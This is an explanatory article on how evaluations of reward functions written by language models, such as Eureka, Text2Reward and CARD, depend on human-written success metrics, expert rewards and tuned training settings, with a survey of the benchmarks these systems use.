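# How evaluations of reward functions written by language models depend on human success metrics

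## What does it mean to score a reward function that a language model wrote?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act well in an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state (the joint angles of a simulated robot arm, for instance) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward, in which later rewards usually count for somewhat less than earlier ones.

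The reward function produces the number. It is the only part of the standard setup that depends on the task, so training with a different reward function in the same environment produces different behaviour. That behaviour is described by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is a record of the states and actions in one run of a policy, in order.

People usually program reward functions by hand, as Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem*. Two systems published in 2023, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues) and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues), give this job to a language model. Both gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the environment and a short instruction naming the task, and the model returned a reward function as Python code. A survey cited in *Eureka* helps explain the appeal: 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners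 reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said that the results were sub-optimal.

Running the code once shows whether it returns a number or crashes, but not whether an agent would learn the task from that reward. Researchers normally test this indirectly, by training a policy on the reward code and then scoring the policy.

### Opening a cabinet

One of Eureka's tasks puts a simulated Franka robot arm in front of a cabinet. The instruction is "To open the cabinet door". The task comes from Isaac Gym, a robotics simulator with a set of ready-made tasks, and it has a success metric, a human-written function that scores a trained policy on the task. Papers also call this function the fitness function, the task metric or the ground truth, and they write it as F. For the cabinet it is very short:

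F = 1 if the cabinet position exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0.

In the environment's code, the moving part is a drawer, regardless of the instruction's wording. Someone chose the number 0.39, and other people have chosen different criteria. In a comparable task from the ManiSkill benchmark, the drawer must be at least 90% open and almost still.

The metric could also serve as the reward. It would then be a sparse reward, given only for success. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and will hardly ever pull a drawer out to 0.39, so nearly every attempt gets zero reward, and the training algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from aimless movement. A shaped reward also gives credit for progress. MotrixLab's *Franka Open Cabinet*, a version of the task in another simulator, divides the job into approaching the handle, aligning with it, grasping it and pulling, and a shaped reward could give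 credit for each step.

GPT-4 wrote a shaped reward of this sort for Eureka's cabinet. It adds three terms:

- reaching: 1 / (1 + 20d), where d is the distance from the gripper to the handle
- gripping: exp(−20(l + r)), where l and r are the distances from the left and right fingers to the handle
- pulling: exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer has opened

With the drawer shut, the pulling term equals 1 and the other two can add at most 1 each, so the reward is at most 3 per step. At x = 0.1 the pulling term alone is about 7.4, and at x = 0.39 it is about 2,440. Reaching and gripping therefore matter mainly at the start, when they guide the arm to the handle, and after that the pulling term is much larger. The code has no threshold at 0.39, and the reward keeps growing as the drawer opens, whereas under F a drawer at 0.38 and a drawer that nobody touched both score 0.

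### What gets into the score besides the reward

Suppose a robot arm trained on this code opens the drawer in 40% of its runs. The reward function may be bad, or it may be good but the training run was unlucky or used unsuitable settings.

Chance differences between training runs can greatly change a reward function's score. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the search systems Eureka, RF-Agent and their own MLREF on the cabinet task. They trained five policies on the final reward function from each system, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Out of a maximum of 1, Eureka's reward scored 0.397 on average with a standard deviation of 0.202, RF-Agent's scored 0.701 with a standard deviation of 0.200, and MLREF's scored 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.006. On a rough normal approximation, a single run of each would have put Eureka's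 reward ahead of RF-Agent's about one time in seven.

A search usually has enough compute for only one training run per candidate reward function. Eureka trains one policy for each candidate the language model proposes and uses five runs only for the final choice. Liu and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs per candidate during the search and 20,000 in the final test. When they removed parts of their system, the resulting rewards often looked good in the short runs but did worse in the long ones.

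The training settings also matter. They were chosen to suit human-written rewards, which probably lowers the scores of model-written ones. Eureka used settings that the benchmark's makers had tuned to make their own rewards work well. Xie and colleagues tuned theirs until the expert-written rewards gave their best results, then kept them fixed. Eureka also records the best score among ten snapshots of the policy taken during training, which raises its figures, though the same rule applies to every method in the comparison.

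Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) named this indirect procedure the "rollout method" in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and described two ways it goes wrong. It yields false negatives when the reward matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimise it, and false positives when the reward is wrong in a way that the test environment does not expose. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the test does not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. *STARC* (2023), which proposes a way to measure the difference between two rewards directly, also objects that training a policy takes a lot of computation and makes faults in the reward hard to separate from faults in the training.

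False positives can also occur while the score rises. *CriticHack* (2026) studies learned visual rewards, which score images of the robot and are not code, but the problem it describes applies to any score that counts only successes. Task success rose during training, but the policy also acted on the wrong object more often, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Most early failures made little progress and earned little reward. Handling the wrong object looked like progress and earned more, so training turned some of these failures into successes and others into attempts on the wrong object.

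### The reward design problem

The training algorithm's effect on the score is a problem if the evaluation is meant to test whether the reward expresses the user's wishes. It is less of a problem under Eureka's formal statement of the task, which defines the goal as a reward that works well with a particular algorithm.

Ma and colleagues take their definition from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which they cite in its 2010 version. A reward design problem has four parts:

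- M, the world model: the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next. Here it is the simulated arm and cabinet.
- 𝓡, the space of reward functions, from which the designer has to choose one.
- A_M, the training algorithm. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Eureka uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard choice.
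- F, the success metric. It takes a policy and returns a number.

The aim is to find the R in 𝓡 that makes

F(A_M(R))

as large as possible. From the inside out, that means writing a reward, training a policy on it and checking how well the policy does. Eureka adds a text string that describes the task and requires every part of the problem to be code; the output is then the code of R. Under this definition no reward is good in itself. A reward that fails with PPO and would have succeeded with some other algorithm is simply a bad answer to the problem as posed.

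Singh and colleagues introduced the definition to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They proposed that evolution selects the rewards that lead to the highest fitness. Their F scored the whole history of an agent's life, including learning, averaged over many environments. Eureka's F is narrower because it scores only a finished policy in one environment.

Their main experiment shows why the reward and F have to be separate. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The simplest translation of fitness into reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Many rewards beat the best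 one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst, which is not part of F. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent drank far more often and ended up with less food.

So a reward can look quite unlike the metric and still score best on it. GPT-4's cabinet code, which uses exponentials and has no threshold, is an ordinary example. But Singh and colleagues could compare 3,240 rewards only because they had specified F themselves before searching and kept it fixed.

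Eureka also takes the fitness function F as given. Its published algorithm lists F as a required input, along with the task description, the environment code and the language model, and no later step writes or revises it. The method produces only the reward function R. In newer work, Liu and colleagues state the problem in nearly the same symbols, again with F given. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) does too. Its task is to route traffic between satellites in low Earth orbit, and its F consists of network performance figures from a simulation. Such systems can fairly be said to design R automatically, but somebody still had to write the code that defines success.

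### What a paper can score against

The most direct way to score a reward function is with a success metric. For the cabinet, this means training the arm with the reward function, running it in many simulated copies of the scene, and reporting the share in which the drawer passes 0.39.

Many benchmarks also come with an expert reward, the step-by-step reward function that their human authors wrote for the same task. Papers call it the human reward or the oracle reward. It is easy to confuse with the success metric, since people wrote both and both return numbers, but an expert reward exists to train a policy and a success metric exists to grade one. (The term "human reference" covers either, provided that it existed before the evaluation.)

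Papers use the expert reward in two quite different ways. The usual one is as a competitor. Eureka trains one policy on the expert reward and another on the model's reward, and grades both with F. For the Isaac Gym tasks it reports

(model's reward − sparse reward) / |expert reward − sparse reward|,

where each name stands for the F score of policies trained on that reward, and the sparse reward is F itself. The cabinet code above came out at 11.98. That sounds like a rout, but F on this task runs only from 0 to 1, so the top of the fraction cannot exceed 1 and the bottom cannot have been more than about 0.083. The expert reward and the bare metric, in other words, produced policies within roughly eight percentage points of each other, and a small denominator did much of the work. The ratio also depends on F from start to finish: without a success metric there would be nothing to put into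 it.

The expert reward can also be used as a model answer. One computes both rewards on the same transitions and measures how well they agree, without using F. The cabinet code looks bad on this test because its correlation with the expert reward was −0.30. Ma and colleagues present it as a new and better design, and judged by F they are right. Someone who had only the expert reward for comparison would have discarded the code. Gleave and colleagues developed a more careful distance between reward functions, which ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. But it also needs a second reward to compare against, and they say that a ground-truth reward is rarely available outside benchmarks.

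The remaining option is for a judge, either a person or a model, to rate or compare rollouts. Xie and colleagues did this themselves for six locomotion tasks, including a backflip for a one-legged robot, because no expert reward existed for them. They watched 100 rollouts per task and agreed on which ones had succeeded. A judge can also notice things that a formula leaves out. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door, but would still prefer the handle because pulling the edge is more likely to damage the cabinet and the robot. A metric that measures only how far the cabinet has opened would give both a score of 1. However, the verdict depends on the judge, and the judges for the locomotion tasks had built the system they were evaluating.

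A success metric or an expert reward is available only if someone has already written one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the Eureka paper that the fitness function F may not exist for many open-ended tasks. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) states the same formal problem for a racing video game but assumes that F is unavailable during the search. Instead, a vision-language model (a model that takes images or video together with text) compares the trained drivers in pairs, and one of the researchers comments on the winner. If a task has neither a success metric nor an expert reward, what can the reward code be scored against, and how far can the result be trusted?

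## Where do human success metrics enter Eureka and Text2Reward?

Eureka and Text2Reward both ran on an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since deprecated. Newer models may well write better reward code, so the success rates below are a historical starting point. The two systems' reliance on human references is less dated. Eureka needs a success metric to run. Text2Reward can write a reward without one, but its developers needed expert rewards to set up the training, and they needed success rates to show that the code worked.

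### Eureka's search

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. A script extracts only this function, so GPT-4 receives the available variables but not the expert reward or the code of F. On the cabinet task, for example, the prompt doesn't include the number 0.39. The variables still reflect some human design. The observation code for the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged runner, computes the robot's distance to a target and keeps the value from the previous step. The difference between these values is the robot's progress in one step, which is close to what F measures on that task.

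GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried. Eureka trains a policy on each working candidate, scores the policy with F and keeps the candidate with the highest score. Nothing else in the procedure ranks the candidates, so without F the search would stop here with no way to choose among them.

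GPT-4 then receives the winning reward function and a report on its training. The report, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, lists the value of each term of the reward at about ten points in training, together with the episode length and F. F appears under a label such as "success rate", and the prompt includes advice on how to read it, such as an instruction to rewrite the entire reward function if the success rate is always near zero.

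A published log from the Shadow Hand task, in which a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation, suggests how much these F values can matter. The winning reward of the first iteration had a single term, for closeness to the target orientation. Its value rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second reading and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. According to the prompt, near-constant values mean that training cannot optimise the term as written, and GPT-4 should consider changing or discarding it. But F, which counts consecutive successes on this task, climbed from 0 to 8.83 over the same readings. GPT-4 mentioned this in its reply, kept the term and added a penalty for fast spinning. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

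The penalty does not work as GPT-4 described it, because above its threshold it shrinks as the object spins faster. It applies when the object's angular velocity v is above 5, and its size is exp(−10(v − 5)), which is close to 1 just above the threshold and only 0.007 at v = 5.5. Eureka still favours the new version because its F is higher. It selects rewards by the results of training and never checks GPT-4's explanation. Each score comes from a single training run, so the improvement may also have been luck.

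GPT-4's next 16 candidates start from the latest winner, and the prompt leaves out older attempts. After five iterations Eureka returns the reward with the highest F from any of them, which need not be the last one. Ma and colleagues ran this whole search five times per task and reported the best of the five. That makes

5 restarts × 5 iterations × 16 candidates = 400 candidates per task,

or 11,600 for the 29 benchmark tasks, against one expert reward for each task. The number of training runs is somewhat lower because crashed candidates never reach training.

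In the final test, Eureka also uses F to pick the best of each policy's ten snapshots. Someone who used Eureka's reward on a task without a metric would have no score for choosing among them.

### The 52% and the 83%

F measures different quantities across the nine Isaac Gym tasks, such as how long a pole stays balanced or the distance covered in a step. To put the tasks on one scale, Ma and colleagues use the ratio from the cabinet example, which they call the human normalized score. Suppose F is a speed, and policies reach 2 when trained directly on F, 6 when trained on the expert reward, and 7 when trained on Eureka's reward. Eureka's score is then (7 − 2) / |6 − 2| = 1.25. A score of 0 means the method did no better than training directly on F, and 1 means it matched the expert reward.

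The second reading fails if the expert reward does worse than the bare metric. If policies trained on the bare metric reach 2 and those trained on the expert reward reach 1, a method that reaches 1.5 has beaten the expert but scores −0.5.

Very small denominators cause a different problem, as the cabinet's score of 11.98 showed. Ma and colleagues clipped all scores to between 0 and 3 before averaging them. Their headline result is an average normalised improvement of 52% over the 29 tasks, which presumably means that the clipped scores average 1.52. If the cabinet's entry in that average is 11.98, it contributes (3 − 1) / 29, or about 7 of the 52 percentage points. Without clipping, it would have contributed 38. Clipping is sensible here, but the average depends a good deal on the upper limit chosen.

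The 52% is measured relative to the gap between the expert reward and the bare metric, so it doesn't mean that the robots ran 52% faster or succeeded 52% more often. Raw values are easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues also tested a Humanoid in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with forward velocity as F. It scored 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official human reward, a difference of 30%.

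The other headline figure is that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks". In the paper's results section, Eureka matches or exceeds the human level on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 tasks in Dexterity, a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 82.8%, so the 83% almost certainly counts ties as wins.

Expert rewards also shaped one of the baselines, L2R. In this earlier system by Yu and colleagues, a language model chooses among ready-made reward terms and sets their parameters. Ma and colleagues modeled those terms on the parts of the expert rewards, which gave L2R an advantage. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but far worse on the complex ones.

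### When one metric steers the search and grades the result

On both benchmarks, the best rewards from Eureka's first iteration did worse on average than the expert rewards, even though they had already been selected from 16 candidates using F. Later iterations did better than the expert rewards. Ma and colleagues also compared two iterations of 16 candidates with a single batch of 32. The single batch did worse, so passing results back to GPT-4 helped beyond the benefit of having more candidates to choose from. When they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, scores fell, but Eureka still matched or beat the expert rewards on most Isaac tasks. Much of the performance therefore seems to come from the loop around the model, and F drives that loop.

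None of these comparisons measures how much F contributes. The closest is the test of reward reflection, in which Ma and colleagues removed the statistics on individual reward terms from the prompt and left only the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with many variables. This test averaged over the restarts, whereas their other experiments take the best one. The drop shows that statistics on each term help GPT-4 write better rewards when the prompt already includes the score. But both versions included F in the prompt and used it to select the best candidates, so the experiment can't show how Eureka would perform without it.

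One variant of Eureka starts from the expert reward instead of GPT-4's first proposal. On the Kettle task, where two hands bring the spout of a kettle to a bucket, one step of improvement raised the expert reward's success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. The variant beat both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka on every task Ma and colleagues selected for this experiment. They suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The results are consistent with this, although Eureka again used F to choose which rewrites to keep.

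Selecting candidates by a noisy score inflates the winner's score. Suppose that all 16 candidates in a batch are equally good and would average 0.5 on F over many training runs. Suppose also that scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, about what Liu and colleagues measured for Eureka's cabinet reward. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 16 will be around 0.85. The final test removes most of this error because it trains new policies on the winning reward. Some of the error returns if Eureka also used the final averages to choose which of the five restarts to report.

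Fresh training runs don't help if F itself is a poor measure of the task. For example, if yanking the cabinet drawer gets it past 0.39 more reliably than pulling it smoothly, the search will favour a reward that teaches yanking. The final score will also rise, because it is measured with F too. With 400 candidates per task, the search has many chances to find such a reward. The experiment included no comparable search for the expert rewards, although the people who wrote them may have tuned them against the metric beforehand.

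None of this is a fault under the formal definition of the reward design problem, which aims to maximise F. The results are good evidence that Eureka can raise a supplied score, but weaker evidence that its rewards express the task better than the experts' rewards do. A better test of that would be a check that played no part in the search, such as a second metric or a panel of viewers. Ma and colleagues ran a small human-feedback study in which most viewers preferred a Humanoid that ran slightly slower than the one with the best F.

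### Text2Reward

In Text2Reward, GPT-4 writes one reward function, without a search of this kind. It receives an instruction, a description of the environment as Python classes, and general advice about what the reward for a manipulation task usually contains. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and repairs the code, which lowered the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Up to this point, the method uses no success metric and no training.

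Text2Reward's instructions for four of the seven ManiSkill2 benchmark tasks state when the task is finished, which is part of what a success metric would contain. For instance, the robot has opened the cabinet door when the door's position exceeds a target, and the class description gives GPT-4 the variable that holds this target. Eureka's instruction for its own cabinet task has no such condition. Eureka can do without one because GPT-4 learns from the F values whether the last attempt worked.

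Expert rewards enter Text2Reward through the examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues tested a zero-shot version, with no example, and a few-shot version, with one. The example comes from a pool of instructions paired with verified reward code. Experts can fill the pool at the start, and generated rewards can be added later. Text2Reward finds the instruction most similar to the new one and shows GPT-4 its reward code. Xie and colleagues removed the expert reward for the task at hand so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

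It could still copy from a neighbouring task. In Lift Cube the robot has to raise a cube by 0.2 metres, and in Pick Cube it has to carry the cube to a given position. The constants in the published code line up as follows:

| Reward code | Bonus for success | Bonus for grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, Lift Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Few-shot GPT-4, Pick Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert, Pick Cube | 5 | 1 |
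| Few-shot GPT-4, Lift Cube | 5 | 1 |

For both Lift Cube and Pick Cube, GPT-4 almost certainly took the numbers in its reward from the expert reward for the other task. This matters because Pick Cube is one of the tasks on which Text2Reward beat the expert. Xie and colleagues point out that GPT-4's reward for Pick Cube and the expert's have a similar structure but different weights, and conclude that language models can also tune such weights. A simpler explanation is that the weights experts wrote for Lift Cube happened to work well on Pick Cube.

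The few-shot code for the cabinet door has similar traces. Its treatment of the distance to the handle, its tiny penalty on large actions and its starting value of −10 all match the expert reward for Push Chair. But it leaves out the last stage of the expert's cabinet reward, in which the robot brings the door to rest. Xie and colleagues say that this made the policy easier to learn and that the robot finished the task slightly differently. Whether the omission is an improvement depends on whether the user needs the door to stop moving.

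### Training settings tuned to the expert reward

Xie and colleagues used the expert reward both to tune their training settings and to choose the training algorithm, either PPO or SAC (soft actor-critic), so that reward had shaped the training before GPT-4's code ran.

The discount factor, for example, determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. For PPO on ManiSkill2 it was 0.85, so a reward 20 steps in the future counted for 0.85²⁰, or about 4% of its original value. With the factor of 0.99 used for the MuJoCo tasks, it would have counted for 82%. At 0.85 the agent hardly responds to late rewards, so a reward function has to reward progress almost continuously, as the expert ones for Lift Cube and Pick Cube do. A reward function designed differently could fail under these settings and succeed under others.

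Eureka has the same dependence, since the makers of the benchmark tuned its PPO settings. Ma and colleagues found learning less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, and they suspect this tuning is the reason. On a task without a metric or an expert reward, nobody could tune the settings this way. Someone would have to guess them or adjust them while the reward was also uncertain, which would make a failed run hard to interpret.

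### Text2Reward's manipulation results

Xie and colleagues tested the rewards on 17 manipulation tasks, seven from ManiSkill2 and ten from Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They trained five policies per reward and plotted the success rate, as each benchmark defines it, during training. On 13 of the 17 tasks, Text2Reward was comparable to or better than the expert reward.

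Text2Reward did better on four tasks. It reached a higher success rate on Pick Cube and Meta-World's Drawer Open, and learned faster on Open Cabinet Door and Meta-World's Handle Press. The Meta-World experiments used no examples in the prompt, so copied expert code can't explain those two results. The larger number includes ties, as Eureka's 83% does.

Eureka's result is the best of 400 candidates according to F, whereas Text2Reward's comes from code that GPT-4 wrote before anyone had computed a success rate for it. Text2Reward's 13 of 17 is therefore better evidence that a language model can turn an instruction into a working reward without using the metric. The two papers use different tasks and experts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Eureka's 24 of 29.

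Choosing between the zero-shot and few-shot versions of Text2Reward still requires a success rate. The few-shot rewards generally did better, for example on Lift Cube, but the zero-shot reward did better on Turn Faucet. Xie and colleagues could explain this afterward, since the zero-shot code allowed the gripper to push the handle from one side, but it would have been hard to know in advance which version to use.

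Text2Reward also has an interactive mode, in which a person watches the trained robot and GPT-4 revises the reward in response to their comments. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves after seeing videos and a learning curve, but not the code. On Stack Cube, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate of a few-shot reward from zero to nearly 100%. Zero-shot rewards improved less. The videos require no metric, but the learning curve may well have included one, since the curves in the paper show the success rate.

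Without F, Eureka can produce its first 16 candidates but can't continue. Text2Reward can still deliver a reward function, and a person can train a policy on it. But there is no success rate to show whether it worked, so someone has to judge videos of the policy, as Xie and colleagues did for their locomotion tasks.

### What CARD changed

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later introduced CARD, a system designed to search with less computation and less dependence on F. CARD takes its environment descriptions and tasks from Text2Reward and the idea of automatic feedback from Eureka. GPT-4 writes one reward at a time and revises it twice, so F isn't needed to choose the best of a batch of 16. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with about 663,000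 for Eureka.

Success information still reaches GPT-4 at every stage. After each training run, CARD reports the success rate over time along with the values of the reward terms. It also picks the rollouts with the highest and lowest total reward and describes them step by step, including whether each succeeded.

The new element is a test that Sun and colleagues call trajectory preference evaluation. CARD keeps rollouts from earlier training runs and sorts them into successes and failures. When GPT-4 proposes a revised reward, CARD applies it to these old rollouts and computes the average reward per step for each. (A total would favour failures, because an episode often ends as soon as the robot succeeds, and a failed attempt has more steps in which to collect reward.) A perfect reward function ranks every success above every failure:

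lowest average among the successes > highest average among the failures

CARD accepts a reward if it orders stored rollouts with more than 80% accuracy. If the reward fails, CARD skips the training run and gives GPT-4 feedback on which rollouts were misordered. Checking a reward this way takes far less computation than training a policy.

Sun and colleagues describe the test as needing no ground-truth reward, but it still requires labels for which rollouts succeeded. On these benchmarks, those labels come from the same success metric that produces the final score. For a binary metric such as the cabinet's, labeling a rollout "success" or "failure" is the same as computing F for that rollout. The test also needs both successful and failed rollouts. If the first policy never succeeds, there are no successes to rank above the failures, and this is most likely on the hardest tasks.

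In the revisions for Door Unlock, a Meta-World task, labels from the official success metric led GPT-4 to write what was in effect a small success metric into the reward. The first revision made no difference to the results. After feedback about wrongly ordered rollouts, GPT-4 added a bonus of 10 for completing the task, which it defined as having the object within 0.05 of the goal and the gripper partly closed. The success rate then rose considerably.

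On the 12 tasks that Sun and colleagues took from Text2Reward, CARD performed comparably to or better than the expert reward on 10 and clearly better on 3. They also kept Text2Reward's training settings, which had been tuned to expert rewards. On three Meta-World tasks, performance dropped when they removed any one of the three kinds of feedback. But the remaining two always included success rates or success labels, so this experiment, like Eureka's, did not include a version that runs without the success metric.

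Because CARD doesn't select rewards by F, it returns whichever one GPT-4 wrote last, even if an earlier one was better. When Sun and colleagues allowed a third revision, results improved on some of the harder tasks, including Door Unlock, but became considerably worse on Handle Press Side and Turn Faucet. Eureka's rule of keeping the reward with the highest F would have guarded against that. CARD instead relies on stopping after two revisions, and the evidence for that limit consists of success rates on the same benchmark tasks.

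## Which tasks do the benchmarks contain, and which do they leave out?

Papers in this field commonly reuse each other's test tasks. CARD, for example, took its 12 from Text2Reward. Most of the tasks come from four collections: ManiSkill2, Meta-World, Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of two-handed tasks that the Eureka paper calls Dexterity.

### An inventory

Eureka's successors mostly kept its tasks and changed the search method. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree and returns to branches whose rewards scored well on the success metric F. On hard tasks, early candidates often score near zero, so their scores provide little guidance for the search. The language model therefore also estimates how likely each reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and the search gives this estimate less weight as it proceeds.

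Liu and colleagues store individual reward terms in a pool and build each reward as a weighted sum of them. A term's weight depends partly on how closely its value tracks F during training. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, stabilising the best one so far, and combining good ones. It keeps the five rewards with the highest task scores in memory. R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the same family. Liu and colleagues describe it as recombining parts of reward programs and tuning their parameters from preferences.

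Other papers used different kinds of tasks. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* introduced a system called LARGE and tested it in one network simulator. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used small grid worlds in which an agent finds keys and opens doors, plus four simulated robots. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to supply the rewards for training other language models.

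| System or study | Tasks | Where they came from | Who wrote the success metric | Tasks with no human reference beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | 29 | Isaac Gym (9), Bi-DexHands (20) | The suites' makers | 0 |
| Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues | 23 | ManiSkill2 (7), Meta-World (10), new locomotion tasks (6) | The suites' makers; nobody for locomotion | 6 |
| CARD, Sun and colleagues | 12 | ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, by way of Text2Reward | The suites' makers | 0 |
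| RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues | 17 | Isaac Gym, Bi-DexHands | The suites' makers | 0 |
| MLREF, Liu and colleagues | 17 | Isaac Gym (7), Bi-DexHands (10) | The suites' makers | 0 |
| R²E, Chang and colleagues | 14 | Isaac Gym (6), Bi-DexHands (8) | The suites' makers | 0 |
| LARGE | 1 | An open-source satellite simulator | Standard network measures | 0 |
| Sparse-task failures, Wang and colleagues | 13 | MiniGrid (9), MuJoCo (4) | The environments' makers; Wang and colleagues set a distance threshold for reaching | 0 |
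| RLAR, Feng and colleagues | 8 datasets | Mathematics, code, translation, chat | The datasets' makers for answers and unit tests; GPT-5 judges chat and part of translation | 1 (chat) |

The table lists 126 task entries, excluding RLAR, which counts datasets instead of tasks. Of these, 106 come from the four suites, and many are repeats. Every task in MLREF and R²E is also in Eureka's list, and CARD's 12 tasks are among Text2Reward's 17. RF-Agent's tasks probably come from Eureka's list too, since MLREF reuses baseline scores from RF-Agent. If so, the 106 entries cover only 46 different tasks.

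Only six of the 126 entries had no human reference, and even that count is somewhat high. Two of the six are tasks in which a robot must move forward, one for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and one for the four-legged Ant. Hopper's default reward already increases with forward velocity, as Wang and colleagues note, and Isaac Gym has a metric for how fast its own Ant runs. The other four tasks are the front flip, the back flip, lying down and waving a leg.

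Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, is not among its 29 benchmark tasks. Ma and colleagues present it as a truly novel task. They built it by replacing the cube in Isaac Gym's Shadow Hand environment with a pen and writing a sequence of target poses. The environment already tested whether the object had reached its target, so most of the new task's success metric already existed.

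### What a task needs to get in

The papers take their tasks from existing suites, but the methods themselves also limit which tasks can enter.

For a task to be in a benchmark, code must be able to compute success from the simulator's variables. Eureka's 29 metrics all use positions, angles, velocities or elapsed time. The Over task, in which one hand throws an object to the other, requires the object to land within 0.03 of its target. The Scissors task requires a joint to pass −0.3. None of the metrics measure force, damage or how natural a movement looks. Ma and colleagues give "running with natural gait" as an example of a goal that may be hard to express as a fitness function, and they used written human feedback for it instead.

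The simulator must also expose the variables that the reward code uses. Eureka's prompt allows GPT-4 to use only inputs that the environment's class contains. LARGE checks this in a separate step, in which one language-model agent proposes a reward and another looks for each variable in the simulator or tries to derive it from others. If a variable is missing, the proposal goes back for revision. A good idea for a reward can therefore fail because the simulator doesn't provide a quantity it needs.

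The form of the variables also matters. Xie and colleagues found that L2R, the earlier system with ready-made reward terms, worked on only two of their ManiSkill2 tasks. It performed poorly with objects such as an ergonomic chair, because the simulator describes the chair's surface as a cloud of points and L2R requires an object to be a single point. Outside a simulator, no variable holds a cube's position, so when Xie and colleagues moved two trained policies to a physical arm, they had to estimate the cubes' positions using a depth camera and an image-segmentation model.

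Many of the comparisons need an expert reward. Eureka, MLREF and R²E all report scores relative to one. LARGE also needs one to end its search, which stops when a candidate's goodput (the amount of data delivered per second) exceeds that of the simulator's expert reward. Exceeding it in the short search did not guarantee exceeding it in the final test, where the expert reward averaged 1,452 Mbps, against 1,410 for the reward written by Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,324 for GPT-5.4's. This requirement favours tasks for which an expert has already written a reward, whereas automatic reward design would be most useful where nobody has. Wang and colleagues avoided the requirement by writing comparison rewards themselves, but the result then depends on how much effort they put into them.

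A task is suitable only if known training settings give the agent some chance of learning it. LARGE keeps its simulator's default settings, and MLREF follows Eureka's, which came from the makers of the benchmarks. Hard tasks can still qualify. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best of three systems reached a success rate of only 0.313 on Block Stack and 0.415 on Door Close Outward. But if no reward function led to any success under the available settings, every candidate would score zero, and the task would be useless for ranking them. Pen spinning came close to this. Policies trained on it from scratch never completed a cycle, so Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations and then fine-tuned it on the spinning sequence.

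### What happens at the edge

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a task lacks one of these ingredients. In their method, a language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it briefly, and simple rules check for known faults. One rule triggers a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, which may mean that the agent is repeatedly rewarded for intermediate behaviour without completing the task. The language model then receives the warning and revises the code.

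On DoorKey-8×8, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3% with the environment's own sparse reward and 97.6% with the revised reward. The rules worked much less well for HalfCheetah and Hopper, two running robots. These tasks have no yes-or-no definition of success, so the rule that checks for high reward with low success raised false alarms, and the revisions responded to these false alarms. Wang and colleagues replaced that rule with one based on the trend in the agent's total reward, which removed one cause of false alarms but did not produce robust gains.

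Even tasks that satisfy every requirement don't always suit a model-written reward. On LavaGap, a small grid world with lava to avoid, the success rate was 64.4% with the sparse reward alone, 38.2% with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt, and 54.4% after that reward was revised.

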